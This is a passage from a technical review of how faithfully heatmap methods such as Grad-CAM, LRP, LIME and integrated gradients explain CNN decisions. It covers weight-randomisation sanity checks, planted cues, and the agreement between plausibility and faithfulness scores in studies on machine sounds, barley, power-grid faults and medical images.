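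Grad-CAM's overall figure combines widely varying results. Its heatmaps matched the detector's sensitivity well for the toy car and toy tank, but were slightly misleading for the toy train, where bands with higher heatmap scores tended to matter less. Its narrow lead over integrated gradients depends on how the correlations are averaged. Buck and colleagues transform them before averaging, which gives more weight to very high values. A plain mean puts integrated gradients ahead.

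It is not entirely clear from their description what the test measured. In one passage they say they retrained the detector without each band before computing the change in its predictions, but in another they describe feeding the altered spectrogram to the model and don't mention retraining. If the changes came from retrained detectors, they would not show how sensitive the detector explained by the heatmaps is to each band. Some of the p-values also look inconsistent. For the toy train set listed as ToyNscale, a correlation of 0.595 has a p-value of 0.861, while one of −0.154 has a p-value of 0.000.

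Buck and colleagues also measured the detector's ROC area with each band removed. On the development half of the data, removing the lowest band reduced the area from 73.5% to 63.0%, while removing the highest band raised it to 76.8%. They argue that a reliable heatmap should play down bands whose removal has little effect or even helps. This is right for bands with little effect. But if removing a band improves the detector, the detector was using that band and performing worse because of it. A faithful heatmap should mark such a band, and a developer would want to see it.

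The bands are also too wide to test whether a heatmap highlights the right line in a spectrum. In Mey and Neufeld's motor, all 25 orders of the rotation frequency lie below 1,000 Hz, so they would all fall into the lowest band. A heatmap could miss the rotation frequency and still rank the five bands correctly. Machine sounds are often strongest at low frequencies, where the detector was also most sensitive, so even a copy of the spectrogram might have scored well, but the study did not include one as a control.

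## Tests that alter the model or plant a known cue

A removal test alters only the input. Researchers can also alter the network or its training data so that they know something about what the network computes. For example, if they cut every connection from one part of the input to the output, a heatmap that highlights that part is wrong about the network, even if an engineer expected to see it highlighted.

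### Heatmaps from scrambled weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known test of this kind, which replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers. This destroys what the network learned, so a heatmap that stays the same afterwards cannot describe that learning. The main version of the test randomises one layer after another, starting at the output layer, and compares each new heatmap with the original.

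Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on a large photograph classifier and on small networks for digits and clothing images. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. In one case, it produced almost the same heatmap for a child's X-ray whether the network had trained or random weights. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, later found a bug in the test code that had kept these heatmaps identical when early layers changed. They still found that guided backpropagation ignored the last layer.

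In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned no real connection between images and classes. Grad-CAM's heatmaps also changed in this test, breaking into more scattered patches.

Newer results for Grad-CAM agree. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied the test to a crop-disease classifier, using 40 images from four apple classes. The rank correlation between Grad-CAM's new and original heatmaps was 0.39 after the output layer was randomised and 0.18 after the whole network was. SmoothGrad changed much more slowly, and its correlation was still 0.81 after the output layer and the last feature block were randomised.

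LIME passes the randomisation test almost automatically because it works only from the network's outputs. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), the output of a fully randomised image network no longer depended on which segments LIME removed, so LIME gave every segment the same score.

#### LRP-Z and the sign of the scores

Gradient times input, which equals LRP-Z in a plain ReLU network, gave a mixed result. Its heatmaps still showed the object's outline after Adebayo and colleagues randomised several layers. The rank correlation stayed high when they ignored the signs of the scores, but fell to about zero almost immediately when they kept the signs.

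The five-bin network shows how this can happen. Its output weights for imbalance were (3, 0, 0) for the sum map and (0, −8, 2) for the rise map. Suppose a random draw replaces them with (−2, 1, −1) and (0, 2, −2), numbers chosen to make the effect clear.

| Bin | Strength | LRP-Z, trained weights | LRP-Z, random output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| 2 (rotation frequency) | 4 | 12 | −8 |
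| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | −4 | 6 |
| 5 (resonance) | 8 | 16 | −24 |

Without the signs, both heatmaps rank the bins 5, 2, 4, 1, 3, so their rank correlation is 1, compared with −1 when the signs are kept. Software that colours bins by the absolute value of their scores would show an engineer almost the same picture for a trained and a scrambled network. Grad-CAM's heatmap goes dark after scrambling, because the average weights become −2/3 and 0 and the final ReLU sets the negative result to zero.

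These findings probably carry over to fault detectors. One of the networks Adebayo and colleagues tested had two convolutional layers and one hidden dense layer, much like Mey and Neufeld's. They also found that multiplying by the input had the strongest effect on images of digits, which are mostly black. A spectrum with a few strong lines and little between them is similar.

### LRP rules that lose track of the class

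LRP has many rules besides LRP-Z, and Sixt and colleagues showed that several of them largely ignore the upper layers. Their clearest case is the α1β0 rule, which passes relevance down only through positive contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ⁺ is the contribution zᵢⱼ if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit therefore divides its relevance into shares between 0 and 1, and repeating this division evens out differences.

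Suppose every layer has two units, A and B. Unit A passes 70% of its relevance to the A below it and 30% to the B, while unit B passes 40% to A and 60% to B. One class's explanation starts with all its relevance on A, and another's starts with all of it on B. One layer down, A holds 0.7 of the relevance for the first class and 0.4 for the second, a difference of 0.3. Every further layer multiplies the difference by 0.3, so after six layers it is below 0.001 and the two classes have practically the same heatmap.

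LRP-Z avoids this because its shares can be negative. If A passed on 150% and −50%, and B passed on −50% and 150%, the difference between the classes would double at each layer.

Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the product of a long chain of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1. Any starting relevance then produces the same pattern, differing only in size or sign. They also showed the effect in trained networks. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the α1β0 heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical.

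They then measured this convergence without changing any weights. They started LRP from two random sets of relevance values, passed both back through the network, and computed the cosine similarity of the results. Even in a six-layer network for small photographs, the median similarity for the α1β0 rule was above 0.999999. The common α2β1 rule, which gives negative contributions some weight, also converged, but LRP-Z did not.

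A popular compromise uses LRP-Z in the dense layers and one of the αβ rules in the convolutional layers. Its heatmaps change with the class being explained, but Sixt and colleagues found that the change is mostly in the brightness of whole regions, while the details within them stay the same.

Mey and Neufeld used LRP-Z for their main comparison, so this proof does not apply to those heatmaps. However, the result for the six-layer network shows that the problem can also occur in small networks. A fault detector with three or four layers has fewer steps at which relevance can even out, but how much it evens out depends on the weights. An engineer who uses LRP software needs to know which rule it applies.

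*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets such heatmaps more favourably. It argues that they show the input information a network used in its decision, not a score for each input. If so, the heatmaps could still be useful, but an engineer could not use them to rank frequencies by importance.

### The objection that the test favours noise

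Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that weight randomisation is a poor way to rank explanation methods. Five of the six also helped to introduce LRP, so they have an interest in the outcome, but their arguments can be judged independently of that interest.

Two kinds of test gave conflicting results for guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP. Randomising the weights of three image networks changed these methods' explanations little. Yet the same methods clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients in a removal test that replaced parts of each photograph with a blurred copy.

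Part of their explanation is about SSIM (structural similarity index), a common measure of how alike two pictures are. It includes the covariance between the two heatmaps, which is zero on average if one of them is random noise. Low similarity counts as a pass, so a method that returned noise would get nearly the best possible result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave somewhat like noise, which improves their results in this test.

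The other part concerns the networks, whose lower layers stay intact for most of the test when randomisation starts from the top. If those layers do not respond to a frequency, no upper layer can make the output depend on it, and a faithful heatmap should stay dark there throughout. Strong signals also tend to stay important. Binder and colleagues prove a bound for a single unit with random weights centred on zero. If one input is eight times as strong as another, as the resonance is compared with bin 1 in the five-bin spectrum, the weaker input has at most about a 4% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one.

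This argument applies to any ReLU network, including small fault detectors. The argument about skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged, applies only to networks that have them. Randomizing a layer in the last block of one such network hardly changed the class scores, so the heatmap should not have changed much either.

Binder and colleagues accept that a heatmap should respond to changes in the weights. They would use the test only to check for a response, not to compare methods that pass. This seems right, but it does not answer the criticism of the α1β0 rule, because their objections concern scrambled networks and the cat and dog heatmaps came from an intact one.

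Recent results confirm that the measure of similarity can decide the outcome:

- In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), a new variant called SplitLRP had a rank correlation of about 1.00 after the last three layers became random, a clear failure. SSIM was only 0.45–0.56, which suggests a substantial change.
- In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one kind of heatmap kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after full randomisation. The rank correlation between its patches turned negative, and the overlap between the brightest tenths was close to chance.
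- In the original study, SSIM put Grad-CAM's heatmaps about as close to their originals as those of guided backpropagation, although Grad-CAM passed overall.

The outcome also depends on how researchers draw the random weights, as *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) found. It depends on the task too. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld placed two objects in each image and trained separate networks to classify one or the other. On this task, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed, highlighting the object that determined the label.

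Their design would suit machine data. A team could record motors that have both an unbalanced rotor and a cracked bearing, train a separate network to detect each fault, and compare the two networks' heatmaps for the same recording. Because both networks would be trained, this test would avoid the objection that a scrambled network is unlike anything in use.

### Grad-CAM and a network with part of its input cut off

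Taimeskhanov et al. found, as mentioned earlier, that CAM-based methods highlight parts of an image that cannot affect the output. They built their network from VGG16, a standard image classifier, by removing its last pooling step. This left 14 × 14 final feature maps, which feed a dense layer. In that layer, they permanently set to zero every weight connected to the bottom nine rows of the maps.

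Convolutions mix neighbouring pixels, so some of the image below the cut still reaches the output through the rows above. Tracing the connections back shows that the bottom 54 of the image's 224 rows, or 24% of its area, cannot affect the output. The network remained usable, with the correct class among its top five answers for 87.0% of images, compared with 90.4% for the same design without the cut.

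The test used two sets of 100 images. Each image had one animal in the upper part and another of the same kind in the dead zone. One set combined slices of real photographs, and the other came from an image generator. The score is the heatmap's L2 norm in the dead zone divided by its L2 norm over the whole image. The last row of the table was calculated for this report as a comparison.

| Method | Combined photographs | Generated images |
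|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0 | 0 |
| ScoreCAM | 0.199 | 0.185 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.227 | 0.216 |
| EigenCAM | 0.517 | 0.558 |
| Equal brightness everywhere | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Squaring Grad-CAM's 0.227 shows that about 5% of the map's summed squared brightness was in the dead zone. The 0.227 does not mean that 23% of the brightness was there. The 5% is far less than an even spread would give, but the correct value is zero.

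Grad-CAM makes this error because it gives each feature map a single weight. Suppose a simpler version of the five-bin network computes imbalance as 3 × the first value of the sum map, so only bins 1 and 2 can affect the score. The gradients for the sum map are (3, 0, 0), which average 1, so Grad-CAM returns the whole map, (5, 3, 8). The largest value, 8, belongs to the resonance, which cannot affect the score. LRP-Z correctly gives (3, 12, 0, 0, 0).

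HiResCAM weights each position separately and gives (15, 0, 0) in this example. But it has its own error in the masked network, where its heatmap is dark over the bottom 61% of the image, including a large area that affects the output through neighbouring pixels.

Taimeskhanov et al. also proved that the error occurs in an untrained network with one convolutional layer, max-pooling and one linear layer. If the lower half is cut off and the network has more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the input has any activity. Their lower bound on that value increases with the strength of the local signal.

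This failure applies more directly to fault detection than the others in this section. The error disappears in networks that average each feature map before the output, as many modern image networks do. Mey and Neufeld's small network doesn't average them, so it resembles the network in the proof. Training will rarely set whole regions of weights to exactly zero, but weights close to zero can cause a similar error. This error could make an irrelevant resonance bright whenever the same filter responds to both the resonance and the fault.

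### What LIME computes

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, worked out the values that LIME's coefficients approach as the number of altered copies grows. If every copy has the same weight, the coefficient of segment j is

βⱼ = 2 × (E[f | segment j kept] − E[f])

where E[f] is the network's average output over all copies. Since LIME keeps each segment in half of the copies, this equals the average output with the segment minus the average output without it. In the five-bin example, keeping the rotation frequency adds 12 points directly and avoids the 8-point penalty in the half of the copies that keep bin 3. The coefficient is 12 + 4 = 16, as in the earlier calculation.

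For a linear network, the formula becomes

βⱼ = Σᵤ λᵤ (ξᵤ − ξ̄ᵤ)

where the sum covers the points in segment j, λᵤ is the network's weight for point u, ξᵤ is the point's value and ξ̄ᵤ is its replacement. With zeros as the replacement, this is gradient times input, added up over the segment. LIME and LRP-Z then share the same preference for strong inputs, and their agreement is no independent confirmation that either heatmap answers the engineer's question.

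LIME can also miss a band that the detector relies on, because its default for images is to replace a segment with its own average. Suppose a detector adds up all the vibration in a band and multiplies the total by 2. If the band's strengths are 1, 9 and 2, it contributes 24 points. Replacing each value with the average, 4, leaves the total unchanged, so the formula gives the band a coefficient of zero, even if it is the only band the detector uses. This would happen at any strength of vibration, because replacing values with their average never changes their total.

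Features that spread over several segments cause a different distortion. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a detector that outputs 1 only if every part of a shape is present. If the shape lies within one segment, LIME gives that segment a coefficient of 1. If it crosses p segments, each gets about 1/2ᵖ⁻¹. For a fault detector that required four harmonics in four separate bands, LIME would therefore give each band a coefficient of only about 1/8, although removing any one band would stop the alarm. Garreau and Mardaoui still consider the results reassuring for such simple detectors, since LIME gives no credit to irrelevant segments.

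The first formula holds for a network of any size, provided LIME draws enough copies and gives them equal weight. The other two results hold only for linear networks and for all-or-nothing detectors of this kind. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of explanation methods in general to choices that researchers leave unstated, such as the replacement value and how they draw samples.

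For networks that are not linear, Garreau and Mardaoui compared LIME with integrated gradients summed over the same segments. They measured the overlap between the five segments that each method ranked highest, where 1 is a perfect match and random choice gives about 0.05. The overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer, 0.71 for a 12-layer network and 0.35 for a large photograph classifier. Fault detectors are closer in size to the first two, so the linear formula may describe LIME fairly well for them. But none of these networks processed machine data, and the network with one hidden layer was only 35% accurate.

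### Planted captions and abnormal networks

Another approach is to plant a cue in the training data and find out separately whether the network uses it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, wrote captions on photographs of zebras, taxis and cucumbers. They trained four networks on versions of this data whose captions differed in reliability, then tested each network on photographs without captions. If a network's accuracy stayed high, it had relied mainly on the picture, as all four networks did for taxis.

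Fifty people recruited online looked at heatmaps from two of these networks, one trained with reliable captions and one with random captions. For each class, they saw four images and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

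The heatmaps came from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, so the result isn't direct evidence about Grad-CAM, LRP or LIME. A person can also misread a faithful heatmap, and the result doesn't separate those errors from errors in the heatmaps themselves. Engineers who know their machine might do better, but knowing which frequencies to expect could also make them overlook a cue such as power-supply hum. Vielhaben and colleagues' noisy digits are a closer comparison for recorded sound, and LRP did highlight the planted noise in them.

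Planted cues are useful only if researchers know whether the network uses them. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) added a bright pixel to the corner of images from one class, designed to leave the network's predictions unchanged. It tested integrated gradients, occlusion, Shapley value sampling and LIME, and several of these gave the pixel credit. The paper counts this as an error, but an unchanged prediction does not prove that the network ignored the pixel, because the network's score can change without altering the predicted class. Occlusion, for instance, gives credit only if covering the pixel changes the output. Taimeskhanov et al. avoided this uncertainty by cutting connections in their network.

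#### Can heatmaps expose a bad network?

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, made 24 image networks abnormal in different ways and tested whether their heatmaps looked unusual. They measured how far each abnormal network's heatmaps were, averaged over 50 images, from those of 12 normal networks that differed only in their random seeds. A heatmap method counted as detecting an abnormal network if this distance was larger than for any normal network.

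| What was abnormal | Networks | Detected by Grad-CAM | Detected by integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy, restyled or deliberately misleading images | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Hidden trigger that causes wrong answers | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Class number printed in a corner of some training images | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| One class missing from the training data | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Blurred faces in the training data | 1 | 0 | 0 |

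Most of the networks in the first row also had visibly lower accuracy, so an ordinary accuracy test would have identified them. The printed class numbers are the closest match to a hum that appears only in faulty recordings, and Grad-CAM detected only one of the four networks with that cue. It also did little better than chance at picking out the images that contained the number, with an ROC area of 53–55% (chance is 50%).

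Grad-CAM did much better at picking out images with a hidden trigger, with ROC areas of 95–99%. This may be partly because the trigger changes the predicted class, and Denain and Steinhardt always explained the predicted class. The heatmap would then change simply because it explained a different class.

Some of the networks may have been missed even though their heatmaps were faithful. A network that never learned one class out of 1,000 can behave almost normally on 50 random images, so a faithful heatmap for those images should look normal too. Likewise, an engineer cannot use a heatmap for one recording to find a problem that affects only other recordings.

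The study did not include LRP or LIME, and all its networks were large photograph classifiers. Its method would be easier to apply to fault detectors, which are small enough to train a dozen times. A team could train some of the networks on faulty recordings with an added artificial hum, remove the hum to confirm that those networks depend on it, and measure how often each explanation method identifies those networks.

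## Studies that measure both plausibility and faithfulness

A team that already has labelled features can score heatmaps for plausibility without running removal tests or altering networks. Those scores would be enough if faithfulness scores ranked explanation methods in roughly the same order. Several studies have scored the same heatmaps for both, but few calculate how well the two rankings agree. Spearman's rank correlation, applied to the studies' published average scores, measures this agreement.

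### Anomalies in pedestrian videos

In *Quantitative Evaluation of Video Explainability Methods via Anomaly Localization*, Zhang, Joukovsky and Deligiannis explained a 3D convolutional network, whose filters move through both time and space. The network classifies 20-frame surveillance clips of pedestrians as normal or anomalous, with a car, cyclist or skater counting as an anomaly. It was trained on labelled clips of both kinds, so it is closer to a fault classifier than to a detector trained only on normal data. It classified 88.9% of the test clips correctly.

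The team calls scores against pixel masks "human-centric" and removal tests "model-centric". The human-centric scores include intersection over union (IoU, also called the Jaccard score), taken at the best-scoring cut-off, and the area under the ROC curve. For the deletion and insertion tests, the team measured how far the output was from its original value, so high deletion scores and low insertion scores are better. The table gives averages over 40 clips, with ranks in brackets. KernelSHAP estimates SHAP values by sampling altered copies of the input, much as LIME does.

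| Method | IoU | ROC area | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.152 (1) | 0.726 (2) | 0.282 (2) | 0.141 (3) |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.123 (2) | 0.624 (7) | 0.003 (8) | 0.575 (8) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.113 (3) | 0.677 (4) | 0.142 (5=) | 0.317 (6) |
| GradSHAP | 0.112 (4) | 0.677 (5) | 0.142 (5=) | 0.303 (5) |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.101 (5) | 0.713 (3) | 0.074 (7) | 0.376 (7) |
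| Occlusion, small patches | 0.099 (6) | 0.581 (8) | 0.201 (3) | 0.101 (2) |
| Occlusion, large patches | 0.097 (7) | 0.743 (1) | 0.299 (1) | 0.146 (4) |
| KernelSHAP | 0.084 (8) | 0.675 (6) | 0.192 (4) | 0.099 (1) |

IoU and the ROC area compare the same heatmaps with the same masks, but their rank correlations with deletion are −0.32 and 0.42. Their rank correlations with insertion are −0.52 and −0.10.

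In occlusion with large patches, each patch covers about 11% of the frame, so the heatmap's bright blocks spill well beyond a distant car and lower IoU. This coarse heatmap still has the highest ROC area, which depends only on how the pixels rank. Guided backpropagation comes second on IoU and last on both removal tests. Zhang and colleagues observed that it behaved like an edge detector and also highlighted ordinary pedestrians.

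The study concludes that perturbation methods, such as LIME and occlusion, are more faithful than gradient methods. But its deletion test may exaggerate the difference, because each step lowers the brightness threshold by the same amount, however many pixels that removes. If a heatmap has one very bright pixel and no other above a tenth of its brightness, the test removes only that pixel for about nine-tenths of the steps. A heatmap with a patch of equally bright pixels loses the whole patch at the first step. In this study, gradient methods produced scattered bright pixels and perturbation methods produced patches, so the test removed different amounts of the image for the two groups.

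### Damaged barley

Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, trained one CNN to recognise pink fusarium, a fungal infection that discolours barley, and another to recognise "skinned" kernels, which have lost part of their husk. Both were about 96% accurate. One annotator outlined the relevant areas in 173 images for the first task and 145 for the second, leaving out images where it was not obvious which areas to outline.

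The study compared 13 explanation methods, including LIME, three versions of LRP, and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's heatmap by the one from guided backpropagation. Pixel-flipping replaces the highest-ranked 20% of pixels, in order of rank, with the image's average colour. IROF (iterative removal of features) does the same with whole segments. Higher scores are better on every measure in the table, and all scores are for heatmaps averaged over the three colour channels. The LRP rows are labelled with the rule used for the convolutional layers.

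| Method | Fusarium: ROC area | Fusarium: pixel-flipping | Fusarium: IROF | Skinned: ROC area | Skinned: pixel-flipping | Skinned: IROF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, α1β0 | 0.965 | 0.446 | 0.282 | 0.908 | 0.658 | 0.408 |
| LIME | 0.901 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.809 | 0.835 | 0.821 |
| LRP, γ | 0.848 | 0.492 | 0.273 | 0.702 | 0.573 | 0.339 |
| LRP, α2β1 | 0.825 | 0.391 | 0.253 | 0.768 | 0.571 | 0.391 |
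| Integrated gradients | 0.765 | 0.741 | 0.248 | 0.709 | 0.495 | 0.316 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.715 | 0.079 | 0.143 | 0.709 | 0.484 | 0.278 |
| SHAP | 0.592 | 0.091 | 0.475 | 0.738 | 0.755 | 0.805 |

For skinned kernels, the rankings agree fairly well. Across all 13 methods, the ROC area has a rank correlation of 0.62 with pixel-flipping and 0.82 with IROF. For pink fusarium, the correlations are only 0.29 and 0.36.

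The outlines are a likely reason. Skinning is mechanical damage with a definite place on the kernel. An infected kernel may look unhealthy all over and have other diseases too, so a network can find evidence outside the pink area that the annotator marked. The two removal tests can also disagree. On the fusarium images, SHAP ranked first of the 13 methods on IROF but eleventh on pixel-flipping. SHAP and LIME give one score to each segment, which suits IROF because it removes whole segments. Pixel-flipping has to remove the pixels within a segment in random order because they all have the same score.

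#### The annotator's outlines as heatmaps

Tětková and colleagues also ran pixel-flipping on the outlines, treating them as a heatmap from an explanation method. This heatmap agrees perfectly with the labels by definition. It scored 0.180 for fusarium and 0.499 for skinned kernels, and they conclude that the outlines follow the network's behaviour for skinned kernels but not for fusarium.

The gap between these scores is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two networks react differently to removal. The 13 methods scored between 0.028 and 0.741 on fusarium and between 0.449 and 0.835 on skinned kernels. On both tasks, nine methods scored higher than the outline and four scored lower. The outline is also at a disadvantage because it ranks all the pixels inside it equally. Even so, the outline is a heatmap with perfect plausibility, and it was less faithful than most of the methods.

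#### The effect of settings

For a colour photograph, an explanation method gives each pixel three scores, one per channel, which software has to combine. Averaging the scores keeps their signs, while taking the largest absolute value drops them. For gradient times input on fusarium, changing only this display setting to drop the signs made the heatmap more plausible but less faithful. The ROC area rose from 0.756 to 0.973, and the pixel-flipping score fell from 0.738 to 0.349.

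One possible cause is the blank background, where the input is zero and so are the scores. Pixels that count against the class have negative scores, so they rank below the background. Dropping the signs puts nearly everything on the kernel above the background, which improves the match with an outline drawn on the kernel.

The team chose a method by combining three equally weighted rankings: robustness to changes in the image, quality measured without labels, and agreement with the outlines. LRP with the α1β0 rule came first for both tasks, and they recommend it for their grain data. But it came only seventh on pixel-flipping for fusarium with averaged channels. Sixt and colleagues also found that this rule loses information about the class, so its strong agreement with the outlines does not show that it describes the network's decision. LRP with the γ rule finished second to last for skinned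 kernels in one version of the ranking, so results for LRP can depend heavily on the rule used.

### Power-grid faults with exact labels

The example most similar to the clipped sines comes from electrical engineering. In *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026) used a CNN that recognises 15 kinds of disturbance in voltage waveforms, such as sags (brief drops in voltage), with 98.2% accuracy. A signal generator produced each disturbed waveform along with its undisturbed original, so subtracting one from the other gives the exact location of the disturbance.

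The scores cover 300 waveforms. Relevance mass is the share of the heatmap's total that lies inside the disturbance. Monotonicity is the rank correlation between a window's heatmap score and the drop in probability when only that window is set to zero. Higher scores are better on every measure except deletion, where lower is better.

| Method | IoU | Relevance mass | Insertion | Deletion | Monotonicity |
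|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.715 | 0.669 | 0.450 | 0.294 | 0.220 |
| LIME | 0.639 | 0.754 | 0.451 | 0.293 | 0.052 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.621 | 0.635 | 0.457 | 0.338 | 0.025 |

LIME scores highest for plausibility by relevance mass, and occlusion scores highest by IoU. The two score about the same on deletion and insertion, but occlusion scores far higher on monotonicity. Chen and colleagues infer that LIME's ranking corresponds only weakly to what the classifier responds to. But occlusion makes its heatmap by zeroing the same windows that the monotonicity test zeroes, an advantage it also had in Buck and colleagues' test on machine sounds. Given that advantage, its monotonicity score of only 0.220 is surprising. The scoring may be responsible, since it uses absolute values for the heatmaps but apparently not for the changes in probability.

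Parts of this test are uninformative even though the labels are exact. In eight of the 15 classes, including harmonics and flicker, the disturbance fills almost the entire waveform, so any heatmap has a relevance mass near 1. In three other classes, the disturbance is much shorter than occlusion's window, and occlusion's relevance mass is below 0.04. The averages therefore mostly reflect the remaining four classes. One of these is the interruption, where the voltage drops almost to zero. Occlusion replaces the signal with zeros, which barely changes the input during an interruption, so it assigns the fault little relevance even if the network relies on it.

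The team also averaged occlusion heatmaps over 100 copies of the network with slightly different weights. This improved one faithfulness measure, deletion, from 0.294 to 0.263, but worsened the other, monotonicity, which fell to 0.159. Relevance mass, which is measured against the labels, stayed at 0.669.

### A wood planer and two autoencoders

*Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues, 2026) compared two true anomaly detectors, trained on 4,327 ten-second recordings of a wood planer running normally. One was a standard autoencoder with convolutional and transformer layers. The other was a masked autoencoder with the same design, which learned to fill in small hidden squares of the spectrogram. Over five training runs, the average ROC area for detection was 0.885 for the standard version and 0.864 for the masked one.

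To measure plausibility, the team marked where the anomaly was audible in 46 recordings of broken, stuck or uneven boards. They reduced each heatmap to one value per moment and checked whether the peaks fell in the marked seconds. The best F-score was 0.63 for the masked autoencoder, using plain gradients, and 0.55 for the standard autoencoder, using a map of its squared reconstruction errors.

For faithfulness, they replaced the highlighted parts with the autoencoder's own reconstruction and ran the detector again:

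score = 1 − (error after replacement / original error)

Negative results count as zero. The masked autoencoder scored higher with all six explanation methods. Its error map was the most faithful and matched the marked seconds well. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad located the anomalies well, while integrated gradients and GradSHAP were more faithful but located them less precisely. Grad-CAM did worst overall. The faithfulness and plausibility rankings therefore agree on the best and worst methods but differ on the others.

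The error map is almost guaranteed to score well. If the rest of the recording reconstructs as before, the score equals the share of the original error that lay in the replaced moments. The error map selects the moments with the largest error, so it gets the highest possible score. This is reasonable for a detector whose anomaly score is that error, but it is not independent confirmation. The calculation also makes detectors harder to compare, because a detector whose errors are concentrated in a few moments tends to score higher even when the explanation method is equally accurate.

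One version of the test replaces one-second segments only if they overlap the marked anomaly. Elrashid and colleagues call this faithfulness, but it partly measures plausibility, because a heatmap gets no credit for correctly showing that a detector relies on background noise elsewhere in the recording. Their other version replaces highlighted moments wherever they occur.

Grad-CAM's poor result may come from the network's design. The team computed it at the encoder's last convolutional layer, but skip connections carry information from the encoder straight to the decoder. Information that passes through an earlier skip connection can affect the reconstruction without appearing in that layer.

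### When both scores pick the same winner

Plausibility and faithfulness scores sometimes agree. In *Beyond Occlusion*, Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025) compared three relatives of Grad-CAM (CAM, Grad-CAM++ and HiResCAM) with occlusion and a version of LRP on a CNN that detects prostate cancer in tissue images. All three relatives beat the other two methods on ROAD, the removal test that Song and colleagues examined. Grad-CAM++ and HiResCAM also agreed best with the pathologists' outlines.

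However, broad, smooth heatmaps may score better on both measures, which would make agreement between the two less reassuring. Blurring nearly always improved ROAD scores in Song and colleagues' tests, and the pathologists' outlines include healthy tissue around the cancer.

On a photograph classifier, *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also found that the same methods led on both localisation and deletion, but this time they were LRP and RISE. Grad-CAM was weak on both. These heatmaps were computed at the input layer, where Grad-CAM is not usually applied. At the final layer, plain gradients and guided backpropagation located objects hardly better than chance, yet removing the pixels they ranked highest sharply lowered the network's confidence.

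### Making heatmaps more plausible

Another way to study how plausibility and faithfulness are related is to improve one and measure how the other changes. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured plausibility by how closely explanations matched where people looked. Eye trackers recorded where viewers looked as they named the object in a photograph, explained why it belonged to a class, or searched driving scenes for vehicles.

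The gaze maps, which show where people looked in each image, did worse than Grad-CAM on deletion and insertion for two photograph classifiers. For two object detectors, which draw boxes around vehicles and people, they usually did better than Grad-CAM and its variants, although the viewers knew nothing about the networks. A classifier can use the background to name an object, but a detector has to find the object itself, so it is more likely to rely on the regions people look at. The explanation methods also produced scattered or grid-like heatmaps for the detectors, which made the methods easier to outperform.

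Liu and colleagues then built a variant of Grad-CAM with eight adjustable numbers, which they tuned so that its heatmaps resembled the gaze maps. For the classifiers, plausibility rose and faithfulness fell slightly in most cases. For the detectors, both generally rose. On 5,000 new images, the tuned variant scored 0.756 on deletion and 0.133 on insertion, against 0.741 and 0.109 for ordinary Grad-CAM (higher is better on both). Four of the eight numbers control smoothing, so some of this gain may come from smoothing rather than from matching human attention.

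Even for the detectors, a heatmap's plausibility was a poor guide to its faithfulness. Before the tuning, plausibility across individual images had correlations of 0.18 and 0.09 with insertion for the two detectors, and −0.03 and −0.04 with deletion. The largest of these, 0.18, accounts for about 3% of the variation.

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a brain-scan classifier so that its Grad-CAM heatmap would move with the image when they cropped or flipped it. The heatmap's brightest pixel then fell inside the tumour in 36% of scans, up from 27%. Of the three faithfulness scores, insertion improved from 0.73 to 0.78, deletion worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and IROF stayed at 0.57.

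Context may explain part of the mismatch, because earlier work showed that parts of these scans outside the tumour can reveal its type. The two removal scores also disagree. For the ordinary network, pituitary heatmaps look very good on deletion (area 0.07) but poor on insertion (0.43), while meningioma heatmaps show the reverse (0.69 and 0.96). This would happen if the network tended to classify any badly damaged image as meningioma, whatever the heatmap marked.

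#### Networks trained to resist noise

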